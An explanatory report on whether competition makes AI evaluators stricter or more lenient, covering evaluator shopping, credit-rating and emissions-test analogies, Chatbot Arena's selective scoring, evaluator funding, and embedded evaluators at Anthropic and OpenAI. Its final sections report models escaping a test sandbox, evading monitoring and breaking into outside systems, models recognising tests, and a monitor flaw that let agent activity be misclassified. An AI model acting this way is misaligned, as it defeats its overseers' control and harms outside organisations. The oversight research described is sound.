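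The Stack reported that Anthropic asked for proposals in three areas. The first was tests for the dangers its safety policy covers, such as serious cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. The second was better measurement of advanced abilities and safety. The third was tools for making evaluations, including software that would let people such as biologists build tests without knowing how to program. Anthropic also hoped to hold regular trials with thousands of participants to measure how much models help people.

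Successful applicants would first spend a few weeks on a pilot. If it worked, Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished evaluation. This reduces a newcomer's risk considerably. Suppose a biology group needs $50,000 for a pilot and $500,000 for the full test. Without a buyer, it could lose all $550,000. If Anthropic funds the pilot and promises to buy the result, the group can find out whether the idea works before committing most of its time.

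The terms also allowed groups to publish their evaluations or sell them to others, which matters for competition because a group that can sell only to Anthropic is more like a contractor than a new evaluator. The Stack was unsure whether the programme would lead to a broader set of companies and open projects or whether Anthropic would absorb the work itself. Counting the groups that later worked for other developers or governments, and those that survived after Anthropic's money ran out, would answer this better than counting the tests Anthropic bought.

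Even if many did, this would be evidence that a buyer's money brings in evaluators. Earlier evaluators could have indirectly caused that spending if their success taught Anthropic to want such tests. But Anthropic was also doing its own testing and had plenty of reasons to want better tests whether or not METR was famous.

### Would more evaluation teams help?

In 2023, participants in an online forum discussed what would happen if more groups like ARC Evals appeared. One imagined a law that required companies to get a certificate before training a model past a certain point. Companies might then favour lenient evaluators, which would grow as a result. Alternatively, companies might want to avoid embarrassing failures, so evaluators would compete to find the most faults. But rare and catastrophic faults are the hardest to find, so this competition might reward evaluators for finding easier,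 less serious ones.

A defender of competition replied that several teams would develop better methods than one, and that nobody could realistically limit the field to a single organisation anyway. Someone else suspected that few groups would enter apart from those already worried about human extinction. Both were partly right. Three years later, METR is no longer the only evaluator, but Anthropic and OpenAI still draw on a short list of specialists.

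Participants also disagreed about how much evaluators should share. Other groups run worse tests when a group keeps its techniques secret, but a group that shares them may lose its advantage. If the techniques are public, developers may also train their models to pass the tests.

One proposal was to test evaluators by having a developer send them a mix of ordinary models and deliberately flawed ones, without saying which were which. This might help newcomers, though the participants were more interested in catching bad work. If an unknown group found nine of ten planted flaws and a famous one found seven, Larkfield would have a reason to hire the unknown group. The objections were that making a flawed copy of a large model could double the cost of training, and that someone could release it by accident. Adding the flaw through a little extra training would be much cheaper.

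Another proposal was for evaluators to pay compensation for problems they missed. That might work for ordinary faults, but no evaluator could pay for a catastrophe. Large penalties would also tend to keep out small newcomers, since only an organisation with substantial reserves could accept the risk.

### What could governments do to help newcomers?

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish four ways to develop a test: a government institute builds it, the institute works with contractors, outside groups build it with grants, or the developer builds it. Government development offers security and independence but does little to encourage other evaluators. Grants encourage other evaluators but give officials less control over quality.

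The choice depends on nine criteria, including whether the work needs secret information, how much access to a model it requires, and how urgent it is. The first step is to identify who can build the test, and the second is to identify which of them have suitable incentives and can work quickly. The plan would have government institutes test whether a model can provide detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because this could require classified information. It would fund several outside groups to study whether models help people misuse information that isn't classified, and might require developers to build tests as well. Even this plan for a market would divide much of the work by subject.

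Thurnherr and colleagues want many evaluators partly because governments may cut their own institutes' budgets. They suggest measures to make entry easier, and the table below lists the most relevant ones. They acknowledge the difficulties with liability and guidelines.

| Problem for a newcomer | What a government could do | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and computing power are expensive | Publish tools such as Inspect, and give grants to academic researchers | Established groups benefit from free tools too |
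| Developers won't provide access | Negotiate access on evaluators' behalf | Developers can still refuse if access is voluntary |
| Legal liability is uncertain | Explain the law clearly, or take on the liability for a while | Public support may not be sustainable for long |
| Nobody knows which tests buyers will want | Issue guidelines on which evaluations to develop | Overconfident guidelines could discourage experiments |
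| Buyers don't know the newcomer | Accredit evaluators and publish the requirements | Officials need enough expertise to judge them |

Negotiating access would probably help most in frontier testing, because free software is of little use to a group that can't access the model. Accreditation could backfire if it requires two years of experience with unreleased models, because only groups that already have access would qualify. Thurnherr and colleagues raise a similar worry about meetings to develop best practices, which may not help newcomers if only established groups can attend.

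Some of the proposal's authors work at Apollo Research and SecureBio, outside evaluators that could benefit from this kind of support. The proposal says that creating a market "remains challenging" and suggests that governments may have to bear some newcomers' costs for the next two to four years. Little in it relies on one evaluator's fame to attract others.

### Cause or only sequence?

The timing of the first cases suggests a common cause. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, ARC Evals was testing models for self-replication by early 2023, and the arena opened that April. Zheng and colleagues began their announcement with ChatGPT's success and the constant release of new models, and didn't mention ARC Evals. Better models gave both teams something to measure, and each would probably have started without the other.

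Philanthropic money explains METR's growth better than the arena's. The arena began with university researchers and donated computing power, and later grew with venture capital. Demand from developers explains more of its expansion. By April 2025, it had run more than 300 pre-release evaluations, according to LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025). But developers presumably wanted these tests because the public leaderboard was already well known, so the arena had helped create that demand.

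Evaluators could also have entered the field because they expected laws that had not yet taken effect. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a testing regime would complement rules for particular industries and develop the "muscle" for more general policies. A group that believed this might have started early to be ready. Laws such as Illinois's audit requirement can create buyers whether or not an earlier evaluator has succeeded.

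Buyers have often used different evaluators for different jobs. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* describes how the company had ARC test its models for dangerous abilities, HELM run benchmarks on them, and a contractor work on misuse that could threaten national security. None of them could easily have done the others' work. The groups do compete for staff and grants, and may increasingly compete for access as developers choose whom to grant it to. Public rankings compete more directly, because readers can switch freely between them.

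The arena published its method and data, and later platforms cite it by name. The early ARC Evals pilots were confidential, and no similar series of projects followed them. Openness may explain part of this difference, but access to models may matter more. SciArena and DSArena could begin with models that anyone can use, whereas a group that wanted to repeat the GPT-4 pilot would have needed OpenAI's permission.

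## Does competition make evaluators stricter or more lenient?

Competition can do either, depending largely on who chooses the evaluator. Evaluators compete for trust when the people who rely on a test choose who runs it, but they may compete on leniency if Larkfield chooses who tests its model Heron. Studies of credit ratings and car inspections mostly find leniency when the party being rated or inspected chooses the evaluator. There is less evidence from AI, and most of it concerns a public leaderboard rather than safety tests.

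### Two predictions

Supporters of competition expect evaluators to expose one another's mistakes. An evaluator that passed Heron would look careless if a rival then showed that Heron readily helps people break into hospital computers. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, add that some buyers want strict evaluations. An insurer that covers the damage from faulty AI loses money when an evaluator wrongly passes a product. In commercial property, insurers raised premiums on buildings in disaster-prone areas, and some owners replaced their roofs to get better rates. The paper doesn't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

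Economic theory is divided too. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) describe models in which competition keeps firms honest, because a bad reputation matters only if customers can go elsewhere. In other models, competition makes firms less honest because it reduces the future profits that a good reputation protects.

A made-up case shows how both can be right. Suppose an evaluator could earn an extra $2 million by giving Heron an undeserved pass, with a 20% chance of being caught and losing its business. Without rivals, its future profits might be worth $20 million, so the expected loss is 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million, and cheating doesn't pay. If competition cuts those future profits to $6 million, the expected loss falls to $1.2 million, and cheating pays. But if rivals also rerun each other's tests and raise the chance of discovery to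 40%, the expected loss is $2.4 million, which is more than the evaluator would gain by cheating.

Competition reduces what an evaluator has to lose. It may also make the evaluator more likely to get caught, but only if rivals can repeat the test.

### The arithmetic of evaluator shopping

Evaluator shopping means choosing whichever of several evaluators or test runs gives the most favourable result. It can work even if every evaluator is honest, because tests run honestly are sometimes wrong.

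Suppose Heron is unsafe, and each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it. If Larkfield can try five independent evaluators and show the public a single pass, its chance of getting at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Reporting only the best of several runs similarly inflates a score. Suppose Heron's true score on a test is 70, and each run adds normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so Heron's best of ten runs would average 70 + 1.54 × 5 = 77.7. A rival with a true score of 74 that ran the test once and published the result would usually appear worse than Heron.

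| Number of tries | Chance that an unsafe model gets at least one pass | Average gain from publishing the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 points |
| 2 | 19% | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 41% | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 65% | 7.7 points |
| 27 | 94% | 10.0 points |

Publishing every result removes the gain. The expected average of all ten runs is still 70, with a standard error of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points, so the extra runs make the estimate more accurate instead of inflating it.

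Full publication also changes what readers can infer from a pass. Suppose half of all models are safe, and each evaluator independently passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If each model gets only one test, a model that passes is 90% likely to be safe. If developers can try five evaluators and hide the failures, a model with at least one pass is only 71% likely to be safe. If they must publish every result, readers who see four failures and one pass can calculate that the model's chance of being safe is well below 1%.

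These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. If all five use the same flawed test, they will all pass Heron or all fail it, and shopping around won't help Larkfield. More realistically, suppose 5% of unsafe models have a flaw that every evaluator misses, and the evaluators' other errors are independent and just frequent enough to keep each one's overall error rate at 10%. An unsafe model submitted to all five would then get at least one pass about 28% of the time. A varied group of evaluators will catch more flaws if Larkfield has to publish all their results, but gives it more chances of a lucky pass if it can choose which to publish.

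Some evaluators may also be lenient on purpose. If four of the five catch every unsafe model and the fifth passes half of them, Larkfield needs to try only the fifth, provided it knows which one that is.

### What happened to credit ratings when a third agency grew?

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings, and investors read them for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check how the two older agencies' ratings changed as they faced more competition.

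The older agencies became more generous. When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), the older agencies' ratings of companies rose by an average of 0.19 steps, equivalent to about one in five companies moving up a step. With controls for each company's finances, the effect shrank to about one in nine and was only weakly significant.

The ratings also became less informative. They were less closely related to the yields investors demanded on bonds, and S&P's ratings were worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

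Shopping doesn't explain this well, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company couldn't avoid a bad rating from them by going to Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. Feedback was also slow, since many bonds mature ten or twenty years after their first rating. They found that accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch had grown, which suggests that default wasn't harder to predict there.

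Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, later re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share on corporate ratings. After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between that share and the level of ratings. This weakens the claim that competition inflated ratings, but it is less clear that it explains why ratings became worse at predicting default.

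The evidence from ratings of government debt is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

Competition has sometimes helped, too. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. Other research found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors indirectly pay those analysts and can often tell within months whether a recommendation was good.

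### What happened when garages competed to test cars?

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers a period when the state also fixed the price of a test, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages couldn't compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

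Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 garages, and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. Each additional rival raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, that increase means about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect grew with each rival up to the sixth.

The garages were probably lenient to keep repair customers. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, far more than the test fee. A consultancy that tests Heron and also sells Larkfield other services has a similar incentive.

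Garages with many competitors nearby might have had higher pass rates for other reasons, such as better-kept cars or mechanics who learned tricks from their neighbours. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of city governments and universities. These garages had no customers to lose, and having more garages nearby didn't make them more lenient. At ordinary garages, competition had a larger effect on cars from 2000 or earlier, for which the rules made it easier to hide a fault by clearing the car's stored error codes. It had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

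New garages were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency. New AI evaluators may likewise not improve standards, because a newcomer without a reputation or regular clients might have to be more lenient than established evaluators to win Larkfield's business.

Licensing didn't prevent any of this. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, or about one for every thousand tests, and some of them were undercover. Audits and complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109.

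### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally choose and pay the private auditors who measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. Plants in the control group hired auditors as usual. For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of these auditors' reports, and in the second year the auditors also got a bonus for accuracy.

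Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the usual system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely cleared far fewer plants. The plants reduced their pollution in response.

The experiment is the strongest evidence here that the choice of auditor matters, because the researchers randomly chose which plants got the new system. But they changed several things at once, so the overall result can't show whether random assignment of auditors, central payment, rechecking or the bonus mattered most. They also didn't vary the number of auditors, so the experiment supports taking the choice of auditor away from the inspected company more than it supports having fewer evaluators.

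### Choosing the best score on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence from AI is about developers choosing which of their test results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 2 million votes on Chatbot Arena and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and no academic group appeared to have tested any. Cohere, whose researchers led the study, also competes on the leaderboard.

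The researchers couldn't see other developers' private scores, so they estimated the benefit in other ways. According to the main text, testing 20 versions in their simulation raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten versions. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in.

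The researchers also tested this on the live arena by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the error margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer can exploit that noise by choosing the best score. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

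LMArena also argued that private tests benefit everyone by helping developers find their best model. The objection has some merit, because only part of the gain from selection is luck. Suppose Larkfield tests ten versions of Heron whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 5. The top score will be about 10.9 points above the versions' true average. Half of this gain is real, because the winner is probably a better model than most, and half is luck.

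New votes reduce the luck in Larkfield's score to about 2.7 points if they are combined with an equal number of old votes, and to zero if only the new votes count. In both cases, Larkfield still benefits from having learned which version voters like best, an advantage that a developer allowed only one test doesn't get.

The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. Training on this data seemed to help. When the researchers raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The researchers also found that the arena had almost stopped showing 205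 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired.

Another problem came up in the same month. Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customised to appeal to voters. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. A buyer who read the score and downloaded the public version would have got a different model. Counting only new votes wouldn't solve this problem unless voters were judging the released version.

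In its first public reply to the study, the arena said it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison was disappointed because this didn't answer the complaint about selection. If Larkfield tests 27 versions and releases the one that scored highest, the published score belongs to the released model but is still probably too high.

The operators have since changed some of their rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes after release. Arena also promises to publish a list of retired models. A developer that opens a model to Arena's users before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes to the scoring, such as a measure added in October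 2026 of how reliably agents use the command line.

But Arena still lets developers test several private versions of a model and gives them the results privately. The only limit it has published is its own capacity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every score and allowing perhaps three private versions at once. Readers of the leaderboard still can't tell how many versions a developer tried.

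Yang and Chen (2026) try to work around this in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* They assume that no version is truly better than the rival, and calculate how often the best of k versions would still win by the published margin. The largest k that keeps this chance at 5% or less is the number of versions a developer could have tried in private without undermining the claim. That number depends on how similar the versions are, since near-copies make mostly the same mistakes and so give a developer fewer separate chances to win by luck. In their examples, 27 related versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The 10 points in the last row of the table above is therefore too high for a family of similar models.

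They also found that many rankings lack statistical support even without selection. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions, they checked 394 claims that a model was better than the one just below it. Only three had statistical support, even before correcting for hidden tries. Hidden selection could therefore overturn few well-supported claims there, though a company can still advertise a first place it won by luck.

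The arena episode doesn't show that competition among evaluators causes leniency, because Meta got its 27 tries from a single evaluator. If anything, it supports the hope that outsiders will expose errors. Researchers at a developer and several universities found the problem, and the operators changed some of their rules within a year. The researchers could find it because the arena had published much of its data and anyone could visit the site and record which models were competing.

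### Where the comparisons with AI break down

There seems to be no comparable study of safety evaluators, so nobody knows whether having more of them has made their findings more lenient. Evidence from the other industries is useful only where the conditions are similar.

Moody's can rate a company's bonds from public accounts without the company's consent. An evaluator can test a public version of Heron without Larkfield's consent, but not an unreleased one. Safety testing before release is more like rating structured products, which are bundles of loans and other debts. Becker and Milbourn left these products out of their study, and note that issuers could avoid a rating by withholding information. This made it easier to shop for ratings. Kalkar and colleagues write that before the 2008 financial crisis, if one agency refused a bank a top rating, the bank would go to another.

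Car tests and pollution audits also have a legal limit to check against. If a second inspector measures a Gujarat plant and gets a much higher figure, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. But if two evaluators disagree about whether Heron is too dangerous to release, they may have given it different tools or set different thresholds for unacceptable risk. Without agreed standards, a lenient evaluator can defend its result by saying it used a different method.

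Mistakes in AI evaluation may come to light faster or slower than mistakes in credit ratings, depending on what is being tested. Other people can rerun a coding benchmark on a public model within days, so a badly inflated score is risky for the evaluator. But a wrong judgement about catastrophic risk might go unnoticed for years, or forever, because most unsafe models won't cause a catastrophe. Competition should therefore work better for ordinary performance tests than for tests of catastrophic risk, which matter most.

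An evaluator can also lose more than money. METR takes no fees from developers, but it needs access to their models. Buck Shlegeris describes a related difficulty for anyone who rates developers. If Larkfield refuses to disclose something and the rater makes a best guess, a company with bad news does better by hiding it. If the rater marks Larkfield down for its silence, Larkfield's staff may know that the rating is wrong and stop taking it seriously. This happened when the project AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security score because it had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. If several raters competed for Larkfield's cooperation, they would find it harder to mark Larkfield down.

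Having far fewer evaluators than New York has garages does little to protect AI from lenient evaluation. The first few rivals were enough to affect garages' pass rates, and Larkfield can already choose from more than one evaluator.

### Which remedy fixes which failure?

The proposed remedies deal with different problems, and several are of little use alone.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
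|---|---|---|
| Publishing every result | Larkfield shows only its best run | The evaluator may be lenient in every run |
| Registering tests in advance | Someone drops a test or moves the pass mark after seeing the results | The registered test may be too easy |
| Paying from a pooled fund | The evaluator fears losing Larkfield's fees | Larkfield may still choose the evaluator |
| Assigning evaluators at random | Larkfield picks the most lenient one | All the available evaluators may be lenient or unskilled |
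| Repeating some tests | An evaluator is careless or dishonest | The second evaluator needs the same access |
| Accrediting evaluators | Unqualified or conflicted groups do the work | Accredited evaluators can still compete to be easy |

A pooled fund does little if Larkfield still chooses which evaluators get the money, because they will still want to please it. Random assignment addresses this problem more directly. In the example with one lenient evaluator out of five, it cuts an unsafe model's chance of passing from 50% to 10%. Anthropic has proposed that a government agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. This would add a check on quality, but the agency would need to know which evaluators are best.

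Repeat checks need a serious penalty to deter evaluators from granting undeserved passes. If an undeserved pass is worth $2 million to an evaluator and a recheck has a one in ten chance of exposing it, only a penalty above $20 million would deter a purely selfish evaluator. Few small nonprofits could pay that much, so frequent checks or the threat of losing accreditation would probably work better than fines.

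Accreditation is the easiest remedy to overrate. It can keep out people who don't know how to test a model, but it doesn't change what the remaining evaluators gain by being lenient. New York's garages were lenient even though they had licences, and the agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before 2008 had official government status.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary fund. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool their money. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference by developers.

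Koivula and Tlaie's model is Germany's TÜV inspection system. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Members of an association that insures boilers have good reason to want strict inspections, because they share the cost of explosions. AI developers would have less reason, unless the law made them liable for more of the harm their models cause. Koivula and Tlaie accept that strong liability laws are necessary. If the fund is voluntary, a developer can also stop contributing after a bad report.

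### A compulsory fund

In a November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues design a fund to pay independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. An oversight body would decide which groups qualify as IVOs. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from developers, then choose and pay an IVO for each job. Neither developers nor IVOs could help govern the fund.

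Suppose the administrator needs someone to test Heron's hacking ability. Qualified IVOs would bid by submitting a test plan. A committee would first reject bids without adequate methods, security or staff, and only then compare the costs of the rest. If several were good enough, the committee would choose through rotation or open competition. Larkfield could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or missing qualification, but it couldn't choose one itself.

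The winner would get its money in stages, for instance when it finished collecting data and when it delivered its final assessment. To be paid, it would have to follow its plan and justify any changes, so the plan would work as advance registration. It could not earn more by reporting a favourable result or by finding more faults, and Larkfield could not withhold payment over findings it disliked.

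The fund would have five budgets. The largest would pay for ordinary testing. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and investigations of incidents, which neither developers nor the original evaluator could veto. The other three would cover public reports, administration, and grants for shared methods and new evaluators. The oversight body would review some finished jobs, chosen partly at random, and could make an IVO redo unsupported work at the IVO's expense. IVOs could not sell advice to Larkfield on fixing the problems they found.

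This deals with most of the failures in the table, but it has no exact precedent. Public companies in the United States must pay fees to fund the board that oversees their auditors, but they still hire those auditors themselves. Drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, but the reviewer is a government agency. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still depends on Meta for further funding. The Gujarat experiment is closer because it paid auditors centrally and assigned them at random, but those auditors had a simpler job.

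Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary institutions don't exist, including the oversight body, the fund administrator and bodies to certify evaluators. A legislature could create them by law fairly quickly, but staffing them with enough qualified people who don't also work for evaluators or developers would take longer.

A fund would also concentrate power. Larkfield could no longer choose its own evaluator, but it would have good reason to lobby whoever appoints the committee, as would politicians who think evaluators exaggerate AI's dangers. The paper proposes safeguards including fixed terms, conflict-of-interest rules and yearly public audits of the accounts, and suggests that the oversight body could be outside government to protect it from political changes. Kalkar and colleagues leave open how to identify political or ideological bias in evaluators, and the committee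 could be biased in the same way.

According to the paper, leading developers release a model about every two months, so a six-week bidding process for each release would leave little time for testing. The administrator could instead assign an IVO to Larkfield for a year and then replace it with another, though a long assignment gives them more time to become friendly.

The small number of evaluators also limits what a fund can do. If four groups can test for hacking ability and two have conflicts of interest, the committee can choose from only two. Strict rotation would then give each half the work, however well it performed. Kalkar and colleagues would avoid this by letting the results of quality reviews influence later assignments. But they find that AI evaluation lacks reliable methods for many questions. If no one knows how dangerous Heron is, a reviewer can check whether an IVO followed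 its plan, but not whether it was too lenient.

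## What access do outside evaluators get, and on whose terms?

A compulsory fund could choose and pay Larkfield's evaluator, but the evaluator would still need Larkfield to show it how the company trains and uses Heron. Until 2026, most outside evaluators only tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic gave METR nearly the same access as its own staff, while OpenAI's arrangements were shorter and narrower. Both companies kept the right to remove confidential evidence from what the evaluators publish.

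### What tests before release miss

Suppose Larkfield's engineers start using an early version of Heron in March to write code and run experiments. In September, Larkfield gives an evaluator the final version for two weeks and then releases it. If Heron did something dangerous inside the company in May, the September test probably wouldn't reveal it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version isn't enough. First, a model can cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by running unauthorised copies of itself on company computers or tampering with the training of its successor. Second, the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings. Third, models may recognise that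 they are being tested.

Apollo's main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them, evaded its monitoring and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This happened much earlier in development than outside pre-release testing would. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic later disclosed three cases in which its internal models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

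Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had something to gain. But METR had already found good evidence for the point about procedures. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw was in the monitoring system rather than in the model, so an evaluator with only a copy of the model couldn't have found it.

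From February to March, METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessing each model when it is released.

Tests before release are still useful for other risks, such as a customer asking Heron for help with a weapon. For that risk, the most important version to test is the one customers will get.

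### From pledges to agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On September 12, Sam Altman responded with a similar promise for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

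On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions that would make embedded evaluation credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation groups.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees, and that they could also report incidents. The company acknowledged that many details were undecided and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

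OpenAI published its own expectations four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas of work and seven principles. One principle is that assessors should give the company time to fix problems before publishing them. Delay is normal for security flaws, since publishing one immediately could help attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding that Heron deceives its users, who would want to know straight away.

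Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Anthropic summarises it, the companies that signed promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which is much weaker than Altman's promise. Larkfield could arguably keep the accord's promise by hiring an auditor to read its safety documents, without letting anyone see Heron in training.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with Accenture and SecureBio. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which they plausibly do, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

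### How the agreements differ

Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese editor Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports that they can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

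Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. The team will check whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.

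Transluce's job is instead to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the pilot's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the evaluators see? | Almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
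| For how long? | Amodei pledged an ongoing arrangement | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Who pays? | Donors fund METR; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who may publish? | METR | Apollo, which plans two reports | Transluce, but only about released models |
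| What can the company withhold? | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI's agreement with METR initially covers one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR can examine versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour and the warnings from OpenAI's monitoring. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

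Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is supplying expertise more than checking the company's claims.

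### Do the agreements meet the Forum's conditions?

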